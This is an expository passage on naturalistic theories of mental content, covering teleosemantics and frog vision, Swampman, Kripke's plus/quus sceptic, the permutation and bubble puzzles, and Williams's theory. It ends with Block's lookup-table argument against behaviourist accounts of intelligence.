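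Neander's own theory focuses on the producer of the state, the visual system, and asks which features of the world selection favoured it for responding to. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some animals already have, and no frog's eyes have ever been sensitive to nutritional value. They are sensitive to size, darkness and movement. For Neander, the state therefore means roughly that there is something small, dark and moving. She adds a further condition to avoid Dretske's problem about light. The state is about the objects because the visual system responded to light as a means of responding to such objects, and not the other way round.

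On Neander's theory the frog is right about the pellet, but it can still make mistakes. A frog with damage to a brain region called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. Its state then represents the hand or leg as small and dark, when it is neither.

Nicholas Agar combines Millikan's and Neander's answers into *small, dark, moving frog food*, because all these features help explain why the detector spread. Manolo Martínez prefers something like *fly*, because flies are the natural kind in which these features regularly occur together.

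| | What the frog's state represents | Is the frog mistaken about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest causal theory | Whatever causes it | No |
| Dretske's definition of information | A fly or a pellet | No |
| Fodor | Something small, dark and moving, on the most natural reading | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Yes |
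| Martínez | A fly | Yes |

All these philosophers could agree about the frog's anatomy, its evolution and what it will snap at. They disagree about which causal facts fix content, and the causal facts alone do not seem to settle that question.

Paul Pietroski made the choice harder with a story about colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that they enjoy and that occurs in response to red things. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun, and so they escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it protects them from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf, and nothing in the kimu's brain represents red. On Neander's theory, the state means *red*. Pietroski found Millikan's conclusion absurd, because a kimu may never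 have seen a snorf and would happily walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

Carolyn Price defended Millikan's answer with an argument that Davidson or Dennett could have made. She thinks that we ascribe content to make sense of what a creature does, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. One could reply that wanting to see something red is reason enough. But if Price is right about why we ascribe content, a causal theorist has to use rational fit to choose among the causes.

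Neander appealed instead to the purposes of science. Vision scientists generally suppose that the brain represents an object's visible features before any hidden ones, such as whether it is edible, and Millikan's theory reverses this order in the frog. Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) also proposes an empirical test, because intuitions about frogs are a poor guide to which theory is right. Choosing a theory this way is better than relying on intuition, but it resembles Egan's view that the everyday content of a state depends on what we want to explain.

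Some philosophers do not think we have to choose. Dennett considers this kind of indeterminacy harmless. Papineau once held that only creatures with beliefs and desires have determinate contents, but he has since changed his mind. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the frog's content is indeterminate only in the mild way that vague words are, and that human beliefs need not be indeterminate. Egan, who is more pessimistic, wrote in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* that no current informational or teleological theory picks out contents as determinate and fine-grained as those we usually ascribe to mental representations.

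### Shea and more recent work

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea started from detailed case studies in cognitive science rather than anecdotes about frogs, and asked what a representation explains about a system's behaviour. On his account, a system has representations if it meets three requirements. It must produce some outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. Natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilised this behaviour. And the system must produce the outcome through internal states that have useful relations to the world.

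These relations can include an internal state carrying information about something, or a set of internal states having the same structure as a set of things outside, as when the points on a map are arranged like the places they stand for. Shea also does not need to divide a system into a producer and a consumer, which helps because many parts of the brain both send and receive signals. But his theory determines content in a similar way to Millikan's, so it may also assign contents that are too specific.

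Shea's requirements are easy to meet. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet them, but one that also responds to light just about meets the requirement of robustness. Tyler Burge had already objected in 2010 that teleosemantics finds representations in plants and bacteria, where they add nothing to the biological explanation. Some defenders accept that very simple organisms have representations. Peter Schulte instead proposed in 2015 that sensory representation requires a constancy mechanism, such as the one that lets us see a person as the same size while she walks away and her image on the retina shrinks. Schulte was adding Burge's own test for genuine perception to teleosemantics.

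### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing next to it. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and writes what look like articles about radical interpretation, and nobody notices a difference.

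On the usual versions of teleosemantics, Swampman has no thoughts at first, not even the belief that he is in a swamp. He has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so no part of him has a function and none of his states is about anything. He might acquire some contents later, on theories that allow functions to come from learning.

Davidson agreed that Swampman had no thoughts, although he was an interpretivist. He argued that Swampman could not mean what he himself meant by "house", because Swampman had never learned the word in circumstances that would give it that meaning. This follows from Davidson's account of interpretation, in which the interpreter decides that Kurt's "Es regnet" is about rain partly because rain has regularly led him to accept the sentence. Someone who met Swampman at a party would assume his words had a similar history and would find him easy to understand. According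 to Davidson, she would be wrong to think he meant anything by his words, because they have no such history.

Other interpretivists have less reason to agree. The intentional stance predicts Swampman's behavior exactly as well as it predicted Davidson's, so by Dennett's test he has the same beliefs. Lewis's interpreter would find states with the right causal roles, provided Swampman counts as one of our kind. Fodor is a causal theorist, but his conditions concern only what depends on what at a given time, so Swampman meets them if Davidson did. The case therefore divides both interpretivists and causal theorists over whether content requires a history.

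Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no beliefs. Neander replied that we are not used to judging such cases. In nature nothing as intricate as an eye appears without a history of selection, so we assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing, and that his brain states have a purpose too. She and Millikan also compared content with water. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H2O, but that did not make such water possible. In the same way, the fact that we can imagine Swampman having thoughts does not show that he could have any. Biologists already recognise some kinds that depend on history. For example, an exact copy of Ana's son that appeared by accident would not be her offspring.

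Papineau instead allowed that Swampman might have thoughts, but said that teleosemantics is about what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Schulte objected that this gives up the reduction, because if there could be beliefs without selection, being a belief cannot simply consist in having been selected for something.

The comparison with water is also less convincing for conscious experience. Swampman plausibly sees red when he looks at a tomato, since his brain is just like Davidson's. But then it seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that experience depends only on what is inside the head, while Neander and Papineau denied that conscious experience has to involve genuine content.

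A few philosophers have changed the theory of functions instead. In 2014 Bence Nanay combined Dretske's idea that a state represents what it has the function of indicating with his own earlier theory of functions. On that theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, regardless of the trait's history. Swampman's eyes would then have a function from the start. In the online discussion *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, one participant suggests that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because they are easy to understand as adapted to match the world. Another replies that if this only means that the description is useful, it is Dennett's intentional stance and no longer teleosemantics. Nanay can avoid this objection, because whether a trait would contribute to fitness does not depend on whether anyone finds the description useful.

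### From frogs to people

Davidson thought that a creature without language could not have beliefs, so he had little to say about what a frog's visual system represents. Causal theorists have the advantage here because they can explain how an animal that has no language and hardly reasons can still get something wrong, using processes that biologists study for other reasons.

These theories can also rule out the interpretation on which Ana goes to the fridge for white paint to put in her coffee. Papineau starts with her desire. On this account, a desire is for the result that selection or learning favoured it for producing. Ana's is for milk in her coffee, because milk has rewarded her in the past and paint has not. Her belief is true in the circumstances that would guarantee that acting on it satisfies this desire. She therefore believes there is milk in the fridge, and her belief is false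 if the fridge holds only a carton of oat drink. Papineau reaches this result without assuming that Ana is sensible.

Papineau's account is harder to apply to desires that have never rewarded anyone. A man may want to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, or wish for sunny weather. Papineau could say that such desires are new combinations of older concepts, but he would still have to explain how those concepts got their contents. His account of belief also has a gap. Even if all of Ana's beliefs are true, she won't get milk into her coffee unless gravity keeps working, and she may have no beliefs about gravity.

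Abstract concepts are a more general problem. Tomorrow has never caused anyone's thoughts about it, and quarks have always been everywhere, so selection could not have favoured creatures that responded to them rather than to something else. Millikan's answer is that mechanisms can pass on functions to new products. An octopus has a mechanism for matching its skin to its surroundings. When it settles on a seabed that no octopus has seen before, the resulting pattern has the function of hiding it there. Likewise, a mechanism that evolved for learning to recognise faces can give a new brain state the function of recognising Ana. This lets teleosemantics cover concepts of individuals and species, but nobody has yet extended it convincingly to concepts of democracy or quarks. Schweizer concludes that all attempts to find the real content of a representation in natural terms have fallen far short,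 and suggests giving up the search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on teleological theories suggests allowing more time, since philosophers have worked seriously on naturalistic theories of content for only a few decades.

It is also unclear how much of the normative side of thought a causal theory can explain. A pineal gland is supposed to secrete melatonin even if it is diseased and can't, and a frog's visual system can malfunction in the same sense. Defenders of teleosemantics say this kind of norm is purely descriptive and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Such a norm may be enough to explain why Ana's belief about the milk is false. But once she has read the label on the carton, she also ought to give the belief up, and the function of her brain state does not obviously explain why. Teleosemanticists can reply that this question is about good reasoning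 rather than content. Davidson could not separate the two, because he thought a state that never responded to reasons would not be a belief.

Young (2012), in *Grounding Mental Content*, sides with Davidson against Dretske on this point. She argues that content cannot arise from causal structures alone, and that nothing smaller than a whole mind with a past and a future can have it. A causal theorist can reply that the frog's state seems to have content even though the frog has little of a mind. The dispute is harder to settle for human beings. Saul Kripke argued that even a complete account of how someone is disposed to use a word would not show how she ought to use it.

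## Plus, quus and the problem of too many interpretations

Kripke presented this argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he offered it as the argument that struck him when he read Wittgenstein, not as an exact report of Wittgenstein's views.

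Suppose that Ana has never added a number larger than 56. There must be some numbers that she has never added, and a small limit keeps the example simple. She now works out 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic asks her how she knows that this answer fits what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she meant quus, which Kripke defined like this:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

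*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Every sum Ana has done fits both plus and quus. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. The sceptic does not at first deny that she means plus today, as Jackman points out in *Answering Kripke’s Skeptic*. But if nothing about her past made it true that she meant plus then, nothing about her present makes it true that she means plus now. The problem applies to every expression in a language, as Verheggen notes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*.

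Ana might reply that she learned a rule rather than a list of sums. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. Any further rule she mentions will contain words she has used only a finite number of times.

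### Dispositions and calculating machines

A causal theorist will look for the answer in Ana's dispositions. Even before anyone asked her about 68 and 57, she was disposed to say 125, and this seems to show that she meant plus. Kripke had three objections.

Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. A function that departs from plus only for such numbers fits her dispositions just as well as plus does. Imagining her with a much larger brain and a much longer life doesn't settle which function she means, because nobody knows what she would say then. If we stipulate that she would still carry out her intention to add, we assume that she has that intention, which is what the sceptic doubts.

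Ana is also disposed to make mistakes. When she is tired, she forgets to carry and says that 68 + 57 is 115. If she means whichever function matches her answers, she means one that gives 115 here, and she has not made a mistake. This is much like the disjunction problem about the frog.

Finally, if Ana means plus, she ought to answer 125 even on the evenings when she is disposed to answer 115.

Kripke argued that the same problem arises for a pocket calculator, even though it seems to be a physical object that can add. It can handle only finitely many numbers, so its behaviour fits many functions. Its parts can also melt or slip, and we call the resulting answers wrong because its designer wanted it to add. Someone who wanted a machine for a different function might have built the same object and been satisfied with the same answers. So the machine adds only relative to what somebody meant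 it to do, and the sceptic is asking what makes it true that anybody meant addition. A teleosemanticist can explain malfunction without a designer, by appealing to natural selection, but selection too has worked on only finitely many cases.

The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein does not rely on any fact about Ana considered on her own. Other people are entitled to say she means plus as long as her answers agree with theirs often enough.

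### An interpreter's version of the problem

Interpretivists can say more about Ana's mistakes than a simple dispositional theory can. When she checks her sum with a pencil, she crosses out 115 and writes 125. An interpretation on which she meant plus and forgot to carry makes better sense of this than one on which she meant a peculiar function and then changed a correct answer. Interpretivism also includes a standard for how people ought to think from the start.

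They have more trouble with her dispositions being finite. Pautz (2021) asks what could rule out interpreting her as meaning a function that matches plus except for a few numbers near a googolplex, which has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ana will never compute with such numbers, so under either interpretation she is consistent and doesn't act against her own interests. Pautz raises the same question about "game". The word might express a property that differs from being a game only in one remote possible situation, whose description is too long for anyone to understand.

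Names and ordinary predicates raise a similar problem. For a world that contains only Ana, Kurt and the Eiffel Tower, an interpreter could take "Ana" to refer to Kurt, "Kurt" to refer to the Eiffel Tower, and "the Eiffel Tower" to refer to Ana. She could then shift every predicate in the same way.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | Ana | Kurt |
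| "Kurt" | Kurt | The Eiffel Tower |
| "the Eiffel Tower" | The Eiffel Tower | Ana |
| "is German" | True of Kurt | True of the Eiffel Tower |
| "is made of iron" | True of the Eiffel Tower | True of Ana |
| "has climbed" | Relates Ana to the Eiffel Tower | Relates Kurt to Ana |

On the shifted interpretation, "Kurt is German" is about the Eiffel Tower, and it is true because the shifted predicate applies to the Eiffel Tower. "Ana is German" is false on both interpretations. In "Ana has climbed the Eiffel Tower", the names now refer to Kurt and Ana, and the shifted predicate relates Kurt to Ana, so the sentence is still true. "Something is made of iron" stays true because the shifted predicate still applies to one thing. The shift changes the interpretation of every name and predicate without changing the truth value of any sentence.

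The shift can preserve truth conditions as well as truth values. In *Radical parochialism about reference*, Gamester and Williams (2021) give an example in which "Boris Johnson" refers to a toothbrush and "is a Tory" is true of whatever the shift pairs with a Tory. The toothbrush meets this condition in exactly the situations where Johnson is a Tory, so "Boris Johnson is a Tory" is true in the same situations as before. This works for any one-to-one reshuffling.

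Quine, Davidson and Putnam all drew on results of this kind to argue that there is no fact about what a word refers to. The obvious reply is that "Kurt" refers to Kurt because Kurt is causally connected with people's use of his name, and the Eiffel Tower isn't connected with it in the same way. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that an interpreter could reinterpret the word "causes" too. Lewis thought this missed the point, because a causal theorist requires the connection to exist, not just a sentence about it to come out true. But as the frog example showed, the theorist then has to say which of the many causal connections counts.

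### Karl and the bubble

The reshuffling does not change which situations make a whole sentence true. Someone who identifies the content of a belief with its truth conditions, as Lewis did, can therefore accept the reshuffling without concluding that beliefs have indeterminate contents. Lewis also briefly sketched a problem for his own view in 1984. Williams (2016) worked it out in detail in *Representational Scepticism* and called it the bubble puzzle.

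Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, the notes fly up and he catches them. On the ordinary interpretation, he believes that he lives in a world like ours and wants to be rich in it. On another interpretation, he believes that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him and that nothing exists beyond that. He wants to be rich in such a world and does not care what happens in ordinary ones. Either set of beliefs and desires would lead him to hit the seesaw.

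A small example shows why no further choice would separate the two interpretations. Suppose Karl distinguishes four possible situations. The table gives the probability and value he assigns to each situation under each interpretation.

| Situation | Ordinary interpretation | Bubble interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| He hits it and gets rich; the world goes on outside | Probability 0.45, value 10 | Probability 0.05, value 0 |
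| He hits it and gets rich; there is nothing outside | Probability 0.05, value 0 | Probability 0.45, value 10 |
| He leaves it and stays poor; the world goes on outside | Probability 0.45, value 2 | Probability 0.05, value 0 |
| He leaves it and stays poor; there is nothing outside | Probability 0.05, value 0 | Probability 0.45, value 2 |

In Jeffrey's decision theory, hitting the seesaw has the same value on both interpretations (0.5 is the probability that Karl hits it):

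(0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 9

Leaving it alone also has the same value, 1.8, on both interpretations. The two interpretations continue to predict the same choices when Karl gets new evidence. Everything he sees or does happens inside the bubble, so any observation that rules out a situation also rules out its twin, which differs from it only outside the bubble. The proportions within each remaining pair stay the same.

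The representation theorems cannot help here, because they assume that Karl has preferences among far more options than he could choose between. As Williams remarks, none of us can choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies. The details of decision theory do matter, because Lewis's original argument works with Jeffrey's theory but not with the rival theory that Lewis preferred, though Williams describes ways to generalise it.

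The size of the bubble depends on what counts as seeing and doing. It has to include the stars if Karl sees the stars themselves, but it contains only his own sensations if those are all he is directly aware of. This would not have troubled the philosopher George Berkeley, who thought that ordinary objects are made up of ideas in minds and that there is nothing further to think about. For everyone else, the problem is that if both interpretations are correct, there is no fact about whether Karl believes in a universe that extends beyond the bubble or only in a bubble that makes it look as if there were such a universe.

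### Natural properties or good reasons

Lewis proposed that when several interpretations fit Karl's behaviour, the correct one assigns him the more natural contents. He called a property natural if it marks a genuine similarity between things, as having a certain mass or electric charge does. Other properties, such as being either a teapot or a river, group things arbitrarily. He held that naturalness comes in degrees, and that these degrees are objective. Being made of iron is far more natural than being paired with something made of iron, and addition is more natural than quus.

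Kripke had already considered the reply that plus is the simpler hypothesis. He objected that simplicity can help us guess which hypothesis is true, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact to guess. Lewis escapes this objection because he treated naturalness as part of what makes it true that Ana means plus, not as evidence that she does.

It is less clear why thoughts should favour natural properties at all. People think about games, Thursdays and second cousins, none of which has much to do with physics. Without an explanation, Lewis seems to have added the constraint just to get the right answers.

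Building on Brian Weatherson's reading of Lewis, Williams tries to supply the explanation by appealing to substantive rationality. Wherever Karl has gone, he has found that the world continues beyond the places he had already seen. This is good evidence that it continues beyond the places he will never see. Under the bubble interpretation, Karl is consistent and acts sensibly on his beliefs and desires, but he disregards this evidence. The ordinary interpretation makes him more reasonable, so it is the correct one.

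The same approach deals with reshuffled predicates. Suppose Sally notices that iron gates turn red and flaky in the rain, and concludes that iron rusts. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, argues that on a twisted interpretation she would be explaining what she sees with properties unfit to explain anything, and so responding less well to her evidence. He thus derives a preference for natural properties from the demand for good explanations. Lewis's two proposals are closer than they seem, because under his principle of charity, Karl already learns from experience roughly as we do. It remains open whether naturalness matters in its own right or only because reasonable people use natural properties in their explanations.

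### Williams's three layers

Williams fits this remedy into a general theory, which he summarises in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021). He starts with a thermostat containing a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. The thermostat works properly only if particular temperatures produce particular bends. Each bend represents a temperature because it has the function of being produced by that temperature. Williams thinks that human perception gets its content in the same way, except that natural selection has supplied the functions. On his view, a state that controls bodily movement instead represents the movement it has the function of producing.

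Williams does not extend this account to beliefs and desires. Sally believes on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, but it falls overnight. Harry wants world peace and doesn't get it. The wall's standing did not cause Sally's belief, and Harry's desire did not bring about peace, yet nothing in either of them has malfunctioned. Most teleosemanticists look for a more complicated function that covers these cases. Williams instead says that the correct interpretation of the states between perception and action is the one that makes the person most rational, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. The meanings of public words are a third layer, resting on conventions for expressing beliefs.

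Pautz illustrates the theory with an example in which an enemy throws a rock at Sally and she steps aside. She might believe that the rock is coming towards her and want to avoid pain. Or she might believe that it is flying away, want it to hit her, and think that stepping aside will magically turn it round. Both interpretations explain her movement. But her visual state has the function of being produced by approaching objects, which gives her a reason to believe that the rock is approaching. She also has reason to avoid pain and no reason to believe in the magic. The first interpretation therefore makes her more rational.

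The theory needs facts about when evidence justifies a belief and when beliefs and desires justify an action. Williams treats these normative facts as basic, in addition to the physical facts and the functions they give rise to. He needs something like them because the bubble puzzle arises even after we have settled what Karl perceives, what he does and whether he is consistent. His project allows this addition because it aims to explain representation, not justification. He can then use existing theories of justification to predict what human concepts refer to. He hopes to explain, for instance, how we can think about absolutely everything at once.

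### Replies to three critics

Williams supposes that human thought uses word-like states in the brain. Pautz imagines that Sally's inner words for red and green swap throughout her brain for ten seconds. Her experiences stay the same, and she would say and do all the same things. On Williams's view, the correct interpretation depends on each inner word's usual role, so during the swap she has false beliefs about what colour tomatoes look, without any sign of it. Pautz finds this incredible. He also objects that Williams denies beliefs to a person whose brain works as a single network, without a separate state for each belief.

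Williams accepted the objection about the network and revised his theory so that an interpreter should choose a form of interpretation that suits the thinker, with sentence-like contents for those who think in something like sentences and map-like contents for those who think in something like maps. He still holds that hidden processes can matter, because a creature might have all of Sally's experiences and behave as she does while merely looking up its responses in a vast table. This suggests that some hidden differences affect what someone believes, but it does not make the ten-second change in Sally's beliefs more plausible.

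The two also disagree about people without language. Pautz thinks that a person without language who has ordinary human experiences could not believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth, and that Williams cannot explain why. Williams denies that there is anything to explain. He imagines a shepherd without language who watches sheep enter a pen, remembers each one and shuts the gate after the eleventh. If the shepherd can believe that there are eleven sheep, he could believe that there are millions if he had a vastly better memory.

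Williams says something similar about "plus". A thinker who has purely logical concepts could form the concept of number from the principle that two collections have the same number when their members pair off exactly. Philosophers in Frege's tradition have shown how to define every numeral and arithmetical operation on this basis. The definition of addition would then cover all numbers, however large, and exclude Pautz's strange function. This answer is promising if the logical concepts are secure. But Ana has also used "every" and "exactly" only finitely often, so the sceptic can ask about them just as he asked about "count". Williams offers no separate explanation for "game". He thinks the interpretation of the whole person settles what such words refer to, and that there need not be a tidy rule for each one.

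Chalmers thinks Williams needs only one of his two remedies. If perception already represents things as a metre apart, thought can get this content from it. Someone whose bubble extends 100 metres can then think of objects 200 metres away by adding up shorter distances, and no reshuffling outside the bubble can change what she means.

Williams replies that this assumes perception represents distance rather than something that merely matches it nearby. Suppose a twisted relation coincides with being a metre apart everywhere inside the bubble but differs from it elsewhere. Sally's visual state would have the function of responding to the twisted relation as much as to the real one. If the bubble includes everything her ancestors ever saw, selection could not have favoured one relation over the other. The reply is effective against a theory that relies on selected functions alone. Chalmers could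 add another constraint on perceptual content, and Williams admits that someone might make this work. He prefers to keep his account of perception simple and rely on rationality to settle what it leaves open.

Chalmers would also rather fix the content of each concept by a few key inferences than by the rationality of the whole person. For example, "and" stands for whatever makes it valid to infer *p*, and to infer *q*, from "*p* and *q*". Williams explains "and" the same way, but says he has no idea how to pick out the key inferences for "cat" or "carburettor", let alone for an octopus's concepts.

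The philosopher Imogen Dickie raises another objection. As Williams reports it, she imagines a world in which Sally sees several red balls turn upwards in flight and concludes that all red balls do so. In fact an invisible demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet whenever it feels like it, regardless of their colour. In that world, redness explains no more than a twisted substitute would. So Williams cannot say that Sally is more reasonable if her word means *red* than if it means the substitute. Yet Sally can clearly see a ball, follow its path and think about it.

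Williams answers that Sally has reasoned well from misleading evidence, because a good explanation has to be simple, predict the evidence and use the right kind of property, but does not have to be true. He admits that this works only if redness is the right kind of property even in a world where it explains nothing. To defend this, he says that justified methods need to be reliable only in normal worlds, and that a world in which such properties explain nothing is not normal even for those who live there. This lets him keep the verdict that Sally is justified, but his definition of normality comes close to assuming that properties which explain nothing in Sally's world can still make her thoughts about it more reasonable, which is what Dickie questions.

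### Knowledge instead of rationality

In *Knowledge and Content*, Siantonas (2023) looks for a standard that is easier to specify than rationality. The philosopher Timothy Williamson had proposed that the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she knows the most. Siantonas argues that the correct interpretation depends on how well she is disposed to know, not on how much she currently knows.

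He illustrates the difference with a European called Beatrice, who accepts "All swans are white" until reports of black swans arrive from Australia. If "swan" had meant only European swans for her, she would have known before then that all swans are white. Williamson's theory therefore seems to imply that she meant European swans at first and later changed her meaning without noticing. But Beatrice was always disposed to treat a report of a black swan as evidence against her generalisation. This is a good way to gain knowledge if she means swans in general, but a bad one if she means only European swans. So on Siantonas's theory, she meant swans in general all along, and her earlier belief was false.

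Siantonas supports the theory with an argument about what beliefs are for. An animal looking at a log as it walks round it can keep correcting its perception. Someone who believes that Ottawa is the capital of Canada stores this belief and relies on it later without checking it again. A stored representation is useful only if it could not easily have been false, and Siantonas takes this to mean that beliefs aim at knowledge rather than merely at truth.

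Siantonas's theory would presumably rule out the bubble interpretation too, since Karl cannot know that nothing exists outside the bubble if that is false. But "knows" is a mental word, so this is not the kind of theory Fodor wanted. It also depends on what someone would know in normal cases. Siantonas counts a case as normal if it needs no special explanation, even if it is rare. For example, a family may normally meet at Christmas even though snow or illness has kept its members apart in most years.

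### Could we have used another scheme?

Even if "Kurt" determinately refers to Kurt, we can still ask why this should matter to us. Gamester and Williams imagine a people called the Permutes, who speak much as we do but use the word "refers" for a relation that pairs words with different things. They say that "Boris Johnson" refers to a toothbrush, and in their language this is true. Our disagreement with them might be no deeper than one between people who measure a table in feet and say its length is 6.6 and people who measure it in metres and say 2. In that case our interest in reference is parochial, because another relation would serve us equally well.

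Hartry Field argued in 1975 that something like this is true and unremarkable. He compared it to the fact that physicists could have used the word "force" for force multiplied by kinetic energy, and adjusted their laws to match. Gamester and Williams think the comparison is too mild, because force and kinetic energy are both real physical quantities. They compare the shifted relation with "shadow-mass". A region of space has a given shadow-mass if an object with that mass was there five minutes ago. We could use laws about shadow-mass to predict how objects move, but we would be describing the world in terms of the wrong things.

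They argue that whether reference is parochial depends on what we want from it. If we only want to predict behaviour, the Permutes' scheme is just as good as ours. When Sally trips up Sue, we say she intended to, and the Permutes describe her intention with their own twisted relation, but both descriptions predict that Sue will end up on the ground. If we also want to explain behaviour, our scheme is better only if simplicity is objective rather than a matter of what we find convenient.

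The schemes differ more clearly when we use them to state people's reasons. The fact that a sandwich is delicious is a reason for Sally to eat it, but the fact that something paired with the sandwich is paired with something delicious is not, even though both facts hold in exactly the same situations. Causal theorists can also use this argument, since it concerns why we talk about reference, not what reference consists in. A critic can reply that anything true in exactly the same situations as a reason is also a reason, but this implies that Sally has endless strange reasons to eat the sandwich.

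### Whether the theory is still naturalistic

Williams's theory grounds representation in things that do not represent, as he intended. Whether representation fits into a purely natural world depends on the facts about justification. Pautz notes that Williams allows that physical facts might ground these normative facts even if nobody can define one in terms of the other. If so, the physical facts settle what everyone believes. But this would not satisfy Fodor or Dretske, who wanted an account of content that uses only the vocabulary of natural science.

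In *Reply to Critics*, Williams favours an idea from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga that a belief is justified if it comes from a properly functioning system that aims at true beliefs and reliably produces them in normal circumstances. Williams thinks that functions are natural facts, so this account could replace part of his theory's normative vocabulary. However, the account covers only beliefs, and his theory also needs facts about which desires are reasonable and which actions they justify. It also refers to true beliefs, and a belief must have a content before it can be true. A naturalist would have to show that she can use this standard to choose between interpretations without first assuming that one of them is correct.

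Chalmers suggests replacing rationality with validity, since whether an inference preserves truth involves no "ought". But people make many reasonable inferences that don't preserve truth, such as Karl's inference from the places he has seen to the places he hasn't. A theory based on validity also needs a list of the inferences that count, and Chalmers admits that this list is hard to draw up without already knowing what the thoughts are about. Williams needs no such list because he relies on justification as a whole. His theory is therefore naturalistic about perception and bodily movement, but whether it is naturalistic about belief depends on an account of justification that nobody has yet provided.

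## Block's machine that looks up every answer

The American philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known example of something that, like the creature Williams imagined, looks up its responses in a vast table. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he used it to attack the view that intelligence is just the ability to behave intelligently. He meant "intelligence" in the sense of having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

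In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that instead of asking whether machines can think, we ask whether a judge who exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person can tell which is which. Block doubted that the judge's verdict would be reliable. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might display a question about what else came to mind when she thought of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

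So Block replaced the judge with a stricter standard. On the view he attacked, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says to it. The view refers to a capacity because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid may not be disposed to say anything sensible, but could do so in other conditions. The view also avoids a common objection to behaviourism, that an actor can behave as if he were in pain without feeling any. It is hard to see how something without intelligence could perfectly imitate it, but Block's machine is supposed to do this.

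### A table of conversations

A team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour, with one sentence per turn, and keeps those in which the second party's replies are sensible. To make the replies sound like one person's, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth. A smaller version stores a branching tree, with only one reply to each possible remark at each point.

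If the programmers have made no mistakes, the machine can reply sensibly to anything a person types within the hour. Yet Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only compares strings of letters. If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He concluded that no behaviour, disposition or capacity for behaviour is enough for intelligence, which also depends on the kind of processing that produces the behaviour.

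Block claimed only that at least one way of producing sensible replies involves no intelligence. He allowed that an intelligent creature could work differently from us. If friendly Martians published in our journals and enjoyed our films, he thought it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms differed from ours.

The same method could in principle control a body's movements as well as typing. Suppose a creature's eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots, like photographs in a newspaper. There are only finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in an hour. If the other senses work similarly, programmers could in principle list a movement for every possible sequence of sensory input. Block thought that a robot with this list could behave like a person in every situation and still have no intelligence.

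Two years later Christopher Peacocke used a similar case, which Byrne discusses as a possible objection to interpretivism. In Peacocke's example, a computer on Mars controls a brainless human body by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human being would do, given each possible past and each present stimulation. An interpreter who watched the body would credit it with beliefs and desires, but Peacocke held that it had none and was only a "Martian marionette".

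Byrne finds this verdict debatable and thinks the Martians are a distraction. If their intentions mattered, the interpreter would first need to know whether the Martians were thinkers themselves or puppets of someone on Venus. Someone could also shrink the computer and put it inside the skull, and Byrne thinks this should make no difference to what we say about the body's mind. If he is right, any problem comes from the table, not from the computer being far from the body. Byrne adds that an interpretivist can let the ideal interpreter know about the table. That would protect interpretivism in general, but Dennett and Davidson both thought that an interpreter doesn't need to look inside the head.

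### How large the table would be

With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, the number of possible strings of 100 words is:

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and saying 100 words takes only about half a minute. Most of these strings are gibberish, which the machine need never produce, but the interrogator may type it. The branching tree reduces the number a little, because it multiplies only with the interrogator's words. If she contributes 50 of the 100 words, there are still about 10²¹⁵ possibilities. Block's rough figure for an hour's conversation made up only of meaningful sentences was 10¹⁵⁰⁰. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed the interrogator a short paragraph at each turn and counted about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs per turn. At 50 turns an hour, the tree would have more than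 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ branches.

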